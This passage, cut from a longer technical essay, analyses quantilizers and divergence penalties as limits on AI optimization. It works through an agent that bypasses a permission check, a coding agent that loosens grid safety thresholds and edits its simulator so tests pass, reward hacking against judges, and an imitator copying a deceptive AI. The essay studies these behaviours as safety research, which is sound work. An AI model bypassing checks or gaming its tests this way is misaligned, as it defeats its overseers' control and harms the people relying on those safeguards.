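Alexander Turner points out that a baseline can be safe on average and still be a bad one to quantilize. Most of its plans may do nothing of interest. Designers who get a useless plan will probably draw again until they get an interesting one, so the baseline has to be safe among its interesting plans. In the transfer example, the relevant number is d/s, the share of the baseline's successes that involve a bypass. It is 1 in 50,000 for the one-hour limit and 10 in 11 for the one-minute limit.

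This complicates one of MIRI's examples in favour of quantilizers. An agent told to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the baseline gives that plan a low probability, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it. But people hardly ever find a real cure either. Suppose the baseline gives the perverse plan a probability of one in a billion and a real cure a probability of one in a trillion. A quantilizer selective enough to succeed every time would then choose the perverse plan 99.9 percent of the time. Designers who want something far beyond ordinary human achievement need the agent to take an unlikely action, so they can't also confine it to likely ones.

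### What log₂(1/q) bits can buy

One critic argues that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer with a limit on the length of its instructions. The limit is about log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

The argument treats strategies as random strings of bits and shows that each agent scores at least as well as the other, give or take a small constant number of bits. A random string begins with the n bits that describe the best n-bit strategy with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so that strategy makes up about that share of the baseline. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore picks something at least as good. Conversely, a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies will almost certainly include one from the top fraction q within its first few times 1/q entries. Writing down that strategy's position takes only about log₂(1/q) bits, so a perfect optimizer with that many bits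 can specify it.

Researchers had considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and generally found this unsatisfactory. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail too.

The usual reply is that a baseline of human actions changes what the bits can achieve. Suppose people steer a humanoid robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that draws from the top 25 percent of their attempts uses only two bits and does better than they do. With random motor commands as the baseline, two bits would achieve almost nothing, because nearly all such commands leave the robot twitching on the floor. The equivalence still holds with the human baseline, but the perfect optimizer can only use its two bits to choose among things that a person might have done.

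In general, an agent needs log₂(1/D(a)) bits of selection to be sure of an action with baseline probability D(a). The operator chooses the nightly transfer's best compliant plan one night in 20, so that plan requires 4.3 bits, while the bypass requires 19.9. An agent with q = 0.05 applies 4.3 bits of selection, which is 15.6 too few to be sure of the bypass. Each missing bit halves the chance, so the agent chooses the bypass one night in 50,000. For the one-minute limit, the compression method requires 23.3 bits, so any agent that selects hard enough to be sure of it also selects hard enough to be sure of the bypass.

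The equivalence seems correct and is a strong objection to a uniform baseline. With a human baseline, it is the calculation of q in different units.

### Where the baseline comes from

A uniform baseline is the easiest to specify, but it favours short plans. Suppose an agent types random characters from a 64-key keyboard, and the computer ignores everything after the first complete command. If the compliant command takes 40 keystrokes and the bypass takes 30, the bypass is 64¹⁰ times as likely, or about a billion billion times. The average harm is still close to zero because nearly all the typing is gibberish. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, adds that designers would have to select so hard from this baseline that they would need a very accurate score, and that they would find it hard to establish how accurate the score is across all possible plans.

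Recorded human behaviour is a better source, but a small q leaves few recordings to learn from. For tests on three simulated tasks, Carey used 3,835 recordings of people controlling a hopping robot, 901 of people driving a car out of a valley and 380 of people playing video pinball. The top 1 percent of the pinball recordings is only three or four games, so one odd game could make up a quarter or more of the agent's examples. Carey notes that an agent trained this way sees only samples from the baseline and only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, and that either source of error may undermine the guarantee.

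Careful people can also be a poor baseline when their ordinary decisions have very large consequences. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, each of an investor's trades might make or lose a fortune. The quantilizer may multiply the losses by up to 1/q, with no guarantee that the gains will grow too.

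Generative models can supply unlimited samples. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests training a language model on human text and then prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. The model might describe someone who isn't good but believes they are, which fits the prompt equally well. Designers can get better plans by asking for a good and extremely capable person, but Jermyn expects this to raise the odds of bad outcomes too. For example, the model might play a biologist whose helpful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

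The calculation of q shows that a new prompt is an improvement if it lowers d/s. If asking for a capable person makes success and circumvention each ten times as likely, d/s stays the same, and the designers gain only by needing fewer samples.

Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes Jermyn's worry more serious, because the selected plans come from authors who are less and less typical of the training text. Eventually the model may imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a capable and good human. If one sample in a million has such an author, and its plan always looks best, then picking the best of 1,000 samples will select its plan about once in every thousand times we do it.

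One commenter on the post considers this statistical tradeoff fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the training text was never safe. Another suggests feeding the model's outputs back into it, so that its version of a pretty good biologist slowly improves and nobody has to ask for a superhuman one. Jermyn finds this somewhat better than asking directly, but not very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

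### When quantilizers fail, and whether to discard the top

Stuart Armstrong sorts the ways a quantilizer can fail by plotting each action's score against its hidden cost. In the worst case, the score is so bad that every high-scoring action has a high cost, and no value of q helps. In more favourable cases, the designers can still choose q badly. If q is too large, the agent draws too many mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it can draw only costly ones.

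He also considers an agent that combines a tolerance with random selection, drawing from the actions whose scores are within a certain percentage of the best. That set is less likely to include mediocre actions but more likely to contain only costly ones, as it does for the transfer agent with a tolerance of 0.001.

Armstrong proposes changing the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan certainly exists. If an agent has to make one paperclip, the designers could put simple machinery for melting and stretching steel nearby. If one safe plan exists, many similar ones probably do too. The designers have to rely on their judgement that the safe plan will work, but that seems reasonable for a paperclip. For the one-minute transfer, they could install an approved compression tool. If the operator would use it one night in ten, s rises to about 0.1, and an agent with q = 0.1 bypasses the check only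 once in 100,000 nights.

A quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where the most extreme plans should be. Discarding the top would work for the nightly transfer. With q = 0.01, an agent that also discards the top 0.001 of the baseline's probability never bypasses the check, and its average score is still 0.990. The remaining plans have 0.009 of the baseline's probability between them, so the cap on each plan's probability rises from 100 to 111 times its baseline probability.

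But this depends on the ranking. Suppose the agent with the one-minute limit has q = 0.0000011 and discards the top 0.000001. If the bypass ranks first, the cut removes exactly the bypass, and the agent uses the compression method every night. If the compression method ranks first, the cut removes all of it and most of the bypass, so the agent uses the bypass every night. Taylor's guarantee assumes the hidden cost could fall on any action, and under that assumption discarding the top lowers the score and loosens the cap without any benefit. Discarding the top helps when designers have reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

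They might go further and always take the action at the 99th percentile, without any randomness. If they knew the distribution of the score's errors, they could calculate the best percentile. But small mistakes about that distribution can change the answer a lot, and if the chosen action does some hidden harm, the agent will do that harm every time.

### Set q from the measured error of the score

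The introduction *Explained simply quantilizers* treats q as a parameter that designers adjust to their tolerance for risk. Gillen would rather derive q from the reliability of the score.

A simple version uses a result of Taylor's. Suppose that under the baseline, the score differs from the designers' true measure of performance by at most k on average, counting errors in both directions. The cap then guarantees a true performance of at least

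E_Q[U] − k/q

The designers choose the q that maximizes this. For the operator's four plans in the nightly transfer, the best q is about 0.05 if k is below 0.001. If k is a little higher, the best q jumps to 0.95, and the agent then does little more than avoid late starts.

Gillen's own version gives the agent a probability distribution over the true utility of each plan instead of a single score. Designers then need a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on how badly this distribution predicts the true utilities of plans drawn from the baseline. The agent considers every utility function consistent with that limit and chooses the mixture of plans whose worst case across those functions is best. The solution is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also discards the top of the ranking because the estimates there are too noisy to trust, so designers can use the theory to work out when doing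 this is worthwhile.

Turner and Garrett Baker objected that quantilizing leaves important questions unanswered. Gillen replies that the baseline should imitate humans, or at least consist of plans whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that uncertainty about the utility function should determine the threshold.

Designers can estimate the error by having people judge plans held out of the training data. They could also use a theoretical bound, but it may be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16 percent on the error of a digit classifier whose true error is around 1.8 percent. An equally loose bound would put k at 0.0018 when it is really 0.0002, and the transfer agent would use q = 0.95 when it could safely have used 0.05.

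Rare disasters are a harder problem. Gillen's formal model puts all utilities between 0 and 1, which keeps a single disaster from dominating the average. But if the worst leak is a million times as bad as a late transfer, the leak must have utility 0, and the difference between a punctual and a late transfer shrinks to about a millionth. The designers would then have to measure the average error even more precisely than that.

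Commenters also object that nearly every way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so proving a method optimal matters less than picking the right problem. Gillen agrees, and thinks this problem is the right one. Another objection is that designers will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder, and may notice the damage only after crossing a threshold. Gillen hopes they will be less tempted to change a q derived from theory than one set by hand.

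### Limits on optimization when the breaking point is unknown

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find that threshold in advance. They analyse what happens to the true goal when training selects models that score in the top fraction on a proxy, which is mathematically the same as quantilizing over models instead of actions. Drawing on earlier proofs for particular families of distributions, they explain that selecting harder continues to help if the true goal takes extreme values more often than the proxy's error does. If extreme errors are more common, selecting harder first becomes useless and then harmful. Designers can't tell which case they are in because they can't write down the true goal. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early to leave a safety margin, but don't say how large the margin should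 be.

Their argument is a good reason not to search for the best q by lowering it until something goes wrong. It is less of a problem for the bound E_Q[U] − k/q, which holds whatever the value of q at which that happens. To use the bound, people must be able to judge the baseline's outcomes, but they don't have to write down everything they value.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mostly accurate score gives little protection if optimization is unlimited. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The agent's values match theirs except that it gives the crash a value of 1, so a perfect optimizer with these values will always crash the trains.

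Cross and colleagues also prove a more general result for a continuous world. Suppose training guarantees that the agent's values are within a small tolerance α of human values in more than a fraction 1 − β of sampled states. However small α and β are, some value function meets this guarantee but ranks the worst possible state highest. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point. They acknowledge that such a function isn't natural and that they have shown only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it. They suggest quantilizers as one way to limit the danger.

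A quantilizer would help with the railway if it had a good baseline. Suppose a trained signaller leaves both tracks straight on most days and would choose the crash setting once in a million. A quantilizer with this baseline and q = 0.5 would choose the crash setting at most once in 500,000. A uniform baseline would not help, because the crash is one of only four settings and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would choose it every time.

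The same reasoning applies to the spike. If the agent draws from the distribution that the researchers used in their test, it ends up in a state of serious disagreement with probability less than β/q. All values in the model lie between 0 and 1, so the true value falls below the agent's own estimate by at most α + β/q. With α = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. The test doesn't guarantee this bound if the agent draws from a different distribution.

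## Anchor a trained policy to imitation with a divergence penalty

Developers of language models often combine a score with imitation. They train one model to predict trusted behaviour, then train a copy of it to earn a high score, with a penalty for departing from the original. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a reward model. The copy is an *imitation-anchored policy*. If D is the imitation model's distribution over actions and π is the policy's, the training objective is

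maximize E_π[U] − β KL(π‖D), where KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/D(a))

A larger penalty weight β keeps the policy closer to imitation. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to D(a)e^(U(a)/β). *GARDO* (2025) points out that if one action scores g more than another, training therefore multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by e^(g/β).

With β = 0.1, the 0.005 gain from bypassing the permission check raises the odds of choosing the bypass over the best compliant plan by only 5 percent. The agent bypasses the check about 1.3 times in a million nights, compared with once for the trusted operator.

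These figures assume that β stays fixed and that training finds the exact optimum. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. So what does a limit on the divergence guarantee?

### What one nat allows

Suppose we know only that the divergence is at most κ nats. Let d be the baseline probability of the bypass and p its probability under the trained policy, and treat all the other plans as a single outcome. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, a step that *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also uses, so

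p log(p/d) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − d)) ≤ κ

An agent can reach the largest p that satisfies this by reducing the probability of every other plan by the same factor. If d is one in a million and the budget is one nat, that p is about 9.5 percent, or 35 nights a year.

A quantilizer's divergence is at most log(1/q), so one nat corresponds to q = 0.37, which caps the probability of a bypass at 2.7 in a million.

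| Budget in nats | Highest probability of the bypass | Quantilizer with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The budget allows such a large increase in the bypass's probability because it limits an average of logarithms. Making the bypass 95,000 times more likely adds 11.5 nats on the nights when the agent uses it, but the agent uses it on fewer than one night in ten. On the other nights it behaves almost exactly like the operator, which keeps the average low. A quantilizer's cap applies to each action separately, so good behaviour on other nights doesn't raise the limit on the bypass.

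Imitating a more careful operator hardly helps. If the operator would bypass the check once in a trillion nights, a divergence budget of one nat still allows the trained policy to bypass it on 4.3 percent of nights. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, for a fixed budget, the highest bypass probability the policy can reach shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/d), where d is the operator's probability of bypassing the check.

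Whether an agent would use its allowed divergence this way depends on its other options. On an ordinary night, the best-scoring policy within one nat mostly shifts probability from the usual procedure to the best compliant plan, and it bypasses the check about once in 40,000 nights. If the transfer must finish within a minute, only the bypass and the rare compression method succeed, and the best-scoring policy bypasses the check on about 9 percent of nights.

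Imperfect training can also use up the safety margin. A policy whose penalized score falls short of the best by ε has a divergence of ε/β from the best policy. With β = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.001, which is only a fifth of the gain, the divergence is 0.01 nats. That is enough to raise the rate of bypassing from 1.3 nights in a million to about one in 600.

### The anchor can't tell a hack from a good idea

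In the one-minute task, the operator is ten times as likely to use the bypass as the compression method, and both succeed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that at the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the imitation model. The ten-to-one ratio therefore holds at every β.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that this is a problem of missing information. It studies training in which an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If developers record only what the checker accepted, no monitor can tell from the records whether any accepted answers are wrong, and no correction based on those records can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking a loss of correct ones. A KL penalty adds no information about correctness, so it has the same limitation.

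Their solution is to audit some of the accepted answers. In experiments that included a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the number of correct answers. For the nightly transfer, an administrator could read the access logs for a sample of the nights when the transfer was on time.

### An unsure imitator makes departures cheap

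So far the baseline has been the operator's real behaviour, but an imitation model only estimates that behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the anchor much weaker in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose the company replaces its permission server. The operator would comply with the new check, but the old records aren't enough to prove that, so a careful imitator assigns some probability to the operator bypassing it. Because the penalty measures the agent's divergence from the imitator, the agent can make a bypass more likely than the imitator does and incur only a limited penalty.

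Training the imitator better doesn't remove the problem, because training reduces KL(operator‖imitator), while the penalty limits KL(agent‖imitator). Suppose the operator never uses the unchecked backup account, but the imitator uses it with probability one in a million. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, but KL(agent‖operator) is infinite.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its program. One hypothesis is that the operator always complies. A second predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and near-perfect maximization of the agent's score afterwards. The second hypothesis's program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the score and its target level,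 plus a small constant.

Before the event, both hypotheses fit every record equally well, so the twin keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first hypothesis's weight. After the event, the agent can adopt the near-maximizing policy with a divergence at most proportional to Δ. If Δ is 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the first hypothesis's weight and the divergence is about 14 nats. The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it follows the policy.

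The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. More records make unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This result is alarming only if near-maximal scores are dangerous and the agent is capable enough to reach them. The idealized imitator is also impossible to compute, which the paper gives as the main limitation of its negative results. But it is a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so imitators might resemble it more as they improve.

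The experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to a classifier. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines and served as the imitator. A fixed penalty on divergence from the imitator was hard to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy that scored so well that the penalty stopped mattering. The experiment therefore used an agent whose total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

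The agent learned to say nothing, because a student tended to stay silent when the teacher did, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent diverged heavily at the start to establish the silence, then needed almost no further divergence to continue it. With 10 nats, it succeeded only partly. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget.

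A divergence of ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain when the imitative model would produce it only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human writers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment shows that a small divergence is enough for an agent to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, though, and the experiment doesn't test whether high-scoring policies are simple in general.

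They propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps every hypothesis that has enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give the compliant plan probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 1, and the bypass 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The pessimistic imitator gives the compliant plan 0.9 and the bypass 0. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks a person for help.

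If the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an action more probability than the operator does, so any policy within a given divergence budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the operator. The budget is still a weak limit. With a budget of one nat, a policy could give a 9.5 percent probability to an action that the operator would take once in a million nights. The budget completely rules out only actions that the operator would never take.

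Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator. They suggested that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but were reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also have to interrupt its work to ask for help, although these requests should become rarer over time.

### Rare, enormous errors in the score

Anchoring a policy to the operator's exact behaviour can still fail if the score sometimes contains enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare under the baseline. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential.

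If the score is heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average by any amount with almost no divergence. Suppose the baseline probability of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that produces such an error once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average score by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

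If V is light-tailed, the true utility gains almost nothing from this, because a policy with almost no divergence from the baseline must have almost the same average V. Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. More hopefully, they also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the average V as large as we like.

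To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. The best text from the search was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats of divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

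But reward models have been exploited despite their light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true utility are not independent, and that the texts with the largest errors tend to be bad. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model against a weak automated judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

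A ceiling on the score, such as the transfer agent's limit of 1, rules out catastrophic Goodhart but doesn't limit hidden harm. If each bypass causes 0.5 in harm, a policy that uses the whole one-nat budget on bypassing causes about 0.048 in harm a night, 95,000 times as much as the operator. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a capped reward would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

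### Chi-squared penalties

A different measure of divergence can make matters worse. One such measure, *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected score, even if the baseline is the operator.

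The *chi-squared divergence* is a more promising choice. It averages the probability ratio itself, where KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio:

χ²(π‖D) = E_π[π(a)/D(a) − 1]

Making an action 95,000 times likelier therefore adds about 95,000 to the penalty each night the agent takes it, compared with 11.5 under KL. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1.72. Under that limit, a one-in-a-million bypass can reach a probability of 0.13 percent, which is far below the 9.5 percent possible under a KL limit of one nat but still hundreds of times the quantilizer's cap. A careful operator also helps more under chi-squared than under KL, because the highest reachable probability is roughly proportional to the square root of d.

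Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this measure. Suppose the score and the true reward have a correlation of r under the baseline. Measure the improvement in each over the baseline in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [score improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

With r = 0.9, a score improvement of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.63. With χ² = 10, the guarantee falls to −0.42, so the policy may be worse than the baseline. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a related reason for using chi-squared with learned rewards. The possible error in the learned reward grows with the chi-squared divergence, so penalizing that divergence can cancel the error.

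Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. They compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each situation, whereas RLHF compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In one of their simulations, a policy gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the baseline does. Its individual actions look nearly normal, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

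The experiments tested both changes on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, RLHF and a small grid world. In the glucose simulation, the baseline scored −72.6 on the true reward and training without a penalty scored −599, where higher is better. The usual KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, no better than the baseline. KL on occupancy scored −48.9 and chi-squared on occupancy scored −47.6, so most of the improvement came from penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions. In RLHF, where the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, compared with a baseline of 16.37.

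These results use the best penalty weight in each case, but a good weight may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) took a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any weight would rank the last one highest. In one of its four grid worlds, no weight did so in any run, with either a KL or a chi-squared penalty. In another, such a weight existed in at most 30 percent of runs.

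### Too much optimization and too little

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens as the anchor loosens. Their agent knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed score that depends only on outcomes.

They define an agent's performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between two values. The *contemporary value* is the most that designers can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or their wishes. The *primordial value* is the most they can expect from a highly capable agent whose score contains no such information. The primordial value is much lower because a highly capable agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, while a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

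Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so the code still passes. Both are circumventing actions, and together they risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to cause one, because even getting a code change accepted takes competence.

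Theorem 1 gives the least information that a score must contain for full optimization to be safe:

I ≥ (1/α) × KL(V†‖v)

Here I is the number of bits that the score contains about the designers' true preferences, and V† is the safety threshold. The quantity v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The KL divergence is between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V† and v. The quantity α measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about is averaged over possible environments, and α is the largest of these averages.

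If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If α is one in a billion, the score must contain 4 billion bits. A person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion choices. The score needs so much information because any particular safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, and the score must then rank another safe outcome highest.

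The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. An extension allows known groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can be just as large. Independence between the groups still seems doubtful, because people dislike blackouts, leaks and lost data for overlapping reasons, and a model trained on human writing may already have learned many of those reasons.

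Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty whose anchor is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The theorem's parameter for optimization pressure, λ, equals 1/β in the notation used here. If some policies in the mixture can turn out better than others, then however low the limit on the score's information, *some* score within the limit and *some* pressure together beat the contemporary value.

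The proof constructs a score by adding random noise to a tiny multiple of the true reward, then shows that performance improves as pressure rises from zero. This result is modest because it doesn't show that a designer's own faulty score has a useful setting, or how to find the setting if there is one.

The same derivation works with an imitator as the anchor. When pressure first rises from zero, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and the true value under the baseline. For the transfer agent, this covariance is positive unless each bypass does as much harm as about 9,400 late transfers, so a little pressure nearly always helps. The table assumes a hidden harm of 0.5 per bypass and shows what happens as β falls further.

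| β | Bypasses the check | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 nights in a million | 0.9695 |
| 0.005 | 41 nights in a million | 0.9850 |
| 0.002 | 1 night in 4,100 | 0.9899 |
| 0.001 | 1 night in 340 | 0.9885 |
| 0.0005 | 31% of nights | 0.839 |
| 0.0004 | 84% of nights | 0.573 |

The best β is about 0.002, and a value a quarter that size is disastrous. The designers can calculate the best β only if they know both the gain from the bypass and the harm it does. If they overlook the bypass, a lower β will always seem better, judging by the score.

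Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could also keep updating the score while the agent works, by giving feedback and letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems cover only scores that designers fix in advance.

### Whether reasoning models still have the anchor

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty of this kind. Published recipes for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, now differ on whether to include one.

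Some methods keep the divergence penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in its account of how DeepSeek trained R1, an influential reasoning model. *iGRPO* (2026) applies a penalty to every token. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the penalty a small weight of 0.001 for school mathematics problems. In other experiments in the same paper, a standard algorithm collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse. That penalty was for departing from a recent copy of the agent, so it stabilized learning without tying the agent to trusted behaviour.

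Others drop the penalty for practical reasons, not because they have found a better safeguard. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the two graphics processors used for training didn't have enough memory for a second model. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty limits exploration, and the model was meant to learn habits that the original rarely showed, such as stopping its reasoning early.

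These papers show that a reasoning model may have no anchor, though they don't establish what the developers of the largest models do.

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the imitation model with the current version of the agent. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they do this because the penalty eventually overwhelms the reward in long training runs. The paper reports better results from its own method than from either keeping or removing the penalty.

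Replacing the anchor with the latest policy after each round makes a divergence budget much weaker, because any unwanted behavior the agent has learned becomes part of the new baseline. With a budget of one nat per round, the probability of a bypass could rise from one in a million to 9.5 percent in the first round, 68 percent in the second, and 100 percent in the third. Anyone judging such an agent needs to know its total divergence from the original imitator, which may be large even if the penalty in the final round was strict.

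## Check that the limit survives repetition and delegation

A quantilizer that bypasses the permission check on one night in 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 nights. The trusted operator, who would bypass it once in a million nights, has a 1 percent chance over the same period. Ten thousand nights is 27 years for one agent, but a company that runs the agent on 10,000 servers makes as many transfers in one night.

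Designers who know how many transfers the agent will make can choose q accordingly. If the operator bypasses the check with probability d, an agent that quantilizes each of n transfers separately will bypass it at least once with probability at most nd/q. To keep that probability below 5 percent over 10,000 nights, q has to be at least 0.2. At q = 0.2 the agent's average score is 0.975, or about nine late nights a year, compared with fewer than four at q = 0.01.

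The servers also need separate random draws. If they all share one draw, the chance of any bypass on a given night is only one in 10,000, but all 10,000 servers would bypass the check at once.

### How hidden harm adds up

If every bypass does the same hidden harm, the quantilizer's guarantee still holds under repetition. With a harm of 0.5 per bypass, the expected total harm over 10,000 nights is 0.5 for the quantilizer and 0.005 for the operator. The ratio is 100, the same as for one night.

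But harm doesn't have to add up this way. Suppose one bypass exposes half of an encryption key, which is useless by itself, and a later bypass exposes the other half. The chance of two or more bypasses in 10,000 nights is 26 percent for the quantilizer and about one in 20,000 for the operator. The quantilizer is therefore about 5,300 times as likely as the operator to do the harm, even though it stayed within its cap of 100 every night.

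When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it noted that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In Taylor's example, the agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and gets that much utility. The baseline picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. The baseline does this with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. If all the hidden harm comes from such pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the baseline's.

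An agent that quantilizes the two games together ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and draws from the top eighth, which contains every pair that adds up to at least 1.5. Only an eighth of those pairs have both numbers above 0.875, so its expected harm is 8 times the baseline's. Its average total is 1.67, compared with 1.875 for the agent that chooses separately, which gets its extra utility by drawing from a much smaller fraction of the pairs than q.

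In general, an agent that quantilizes n choices separately can make a particular sequence of choices up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. To ensure that no possible year of transfers becomes more than 100 times as likely, designers would have to set q at about 0.987 for each night. The agent would then do little more than skip a quarter of the operator's late starts, and its average score would be 0.968, compared with 0.9675 for the operator. Quantilizing the whole year as one choice raises the average slightly, to about 0.970, but still saves less than one late night a year. Protecting against every possible pattern of harm therefore removes nearly all of the improvement that made the quantilizer attractive.

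Taylor warns against assuming that harm adds up across repeated choices, which would let the designers keep q = 0.01 each night. His example is a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where the baseline does each with probability 1/2. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, the other computer will start it. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the baseline, so if harm added up, the trading AI would be at most twice as harmful as the baseline. But it could be far more harmful, because the baseline would essentially never produce that file.

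Taylor points out that an agent quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't produce it either. The example shows that the assumption can fail, but it doesn't predict what quantilizers would do. Taylor suspects that separate quantilizing is usually safe and asks for a condition that would allow it while ruling out the trading AI. One suggestion is to guard only against harms that a machine learning model could learn to recognize, and to train that model and the quantilizer against each other. This would be easier to compute, but the protection would depend on what the model can recognize.

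### Limit the situations that the agent reaches

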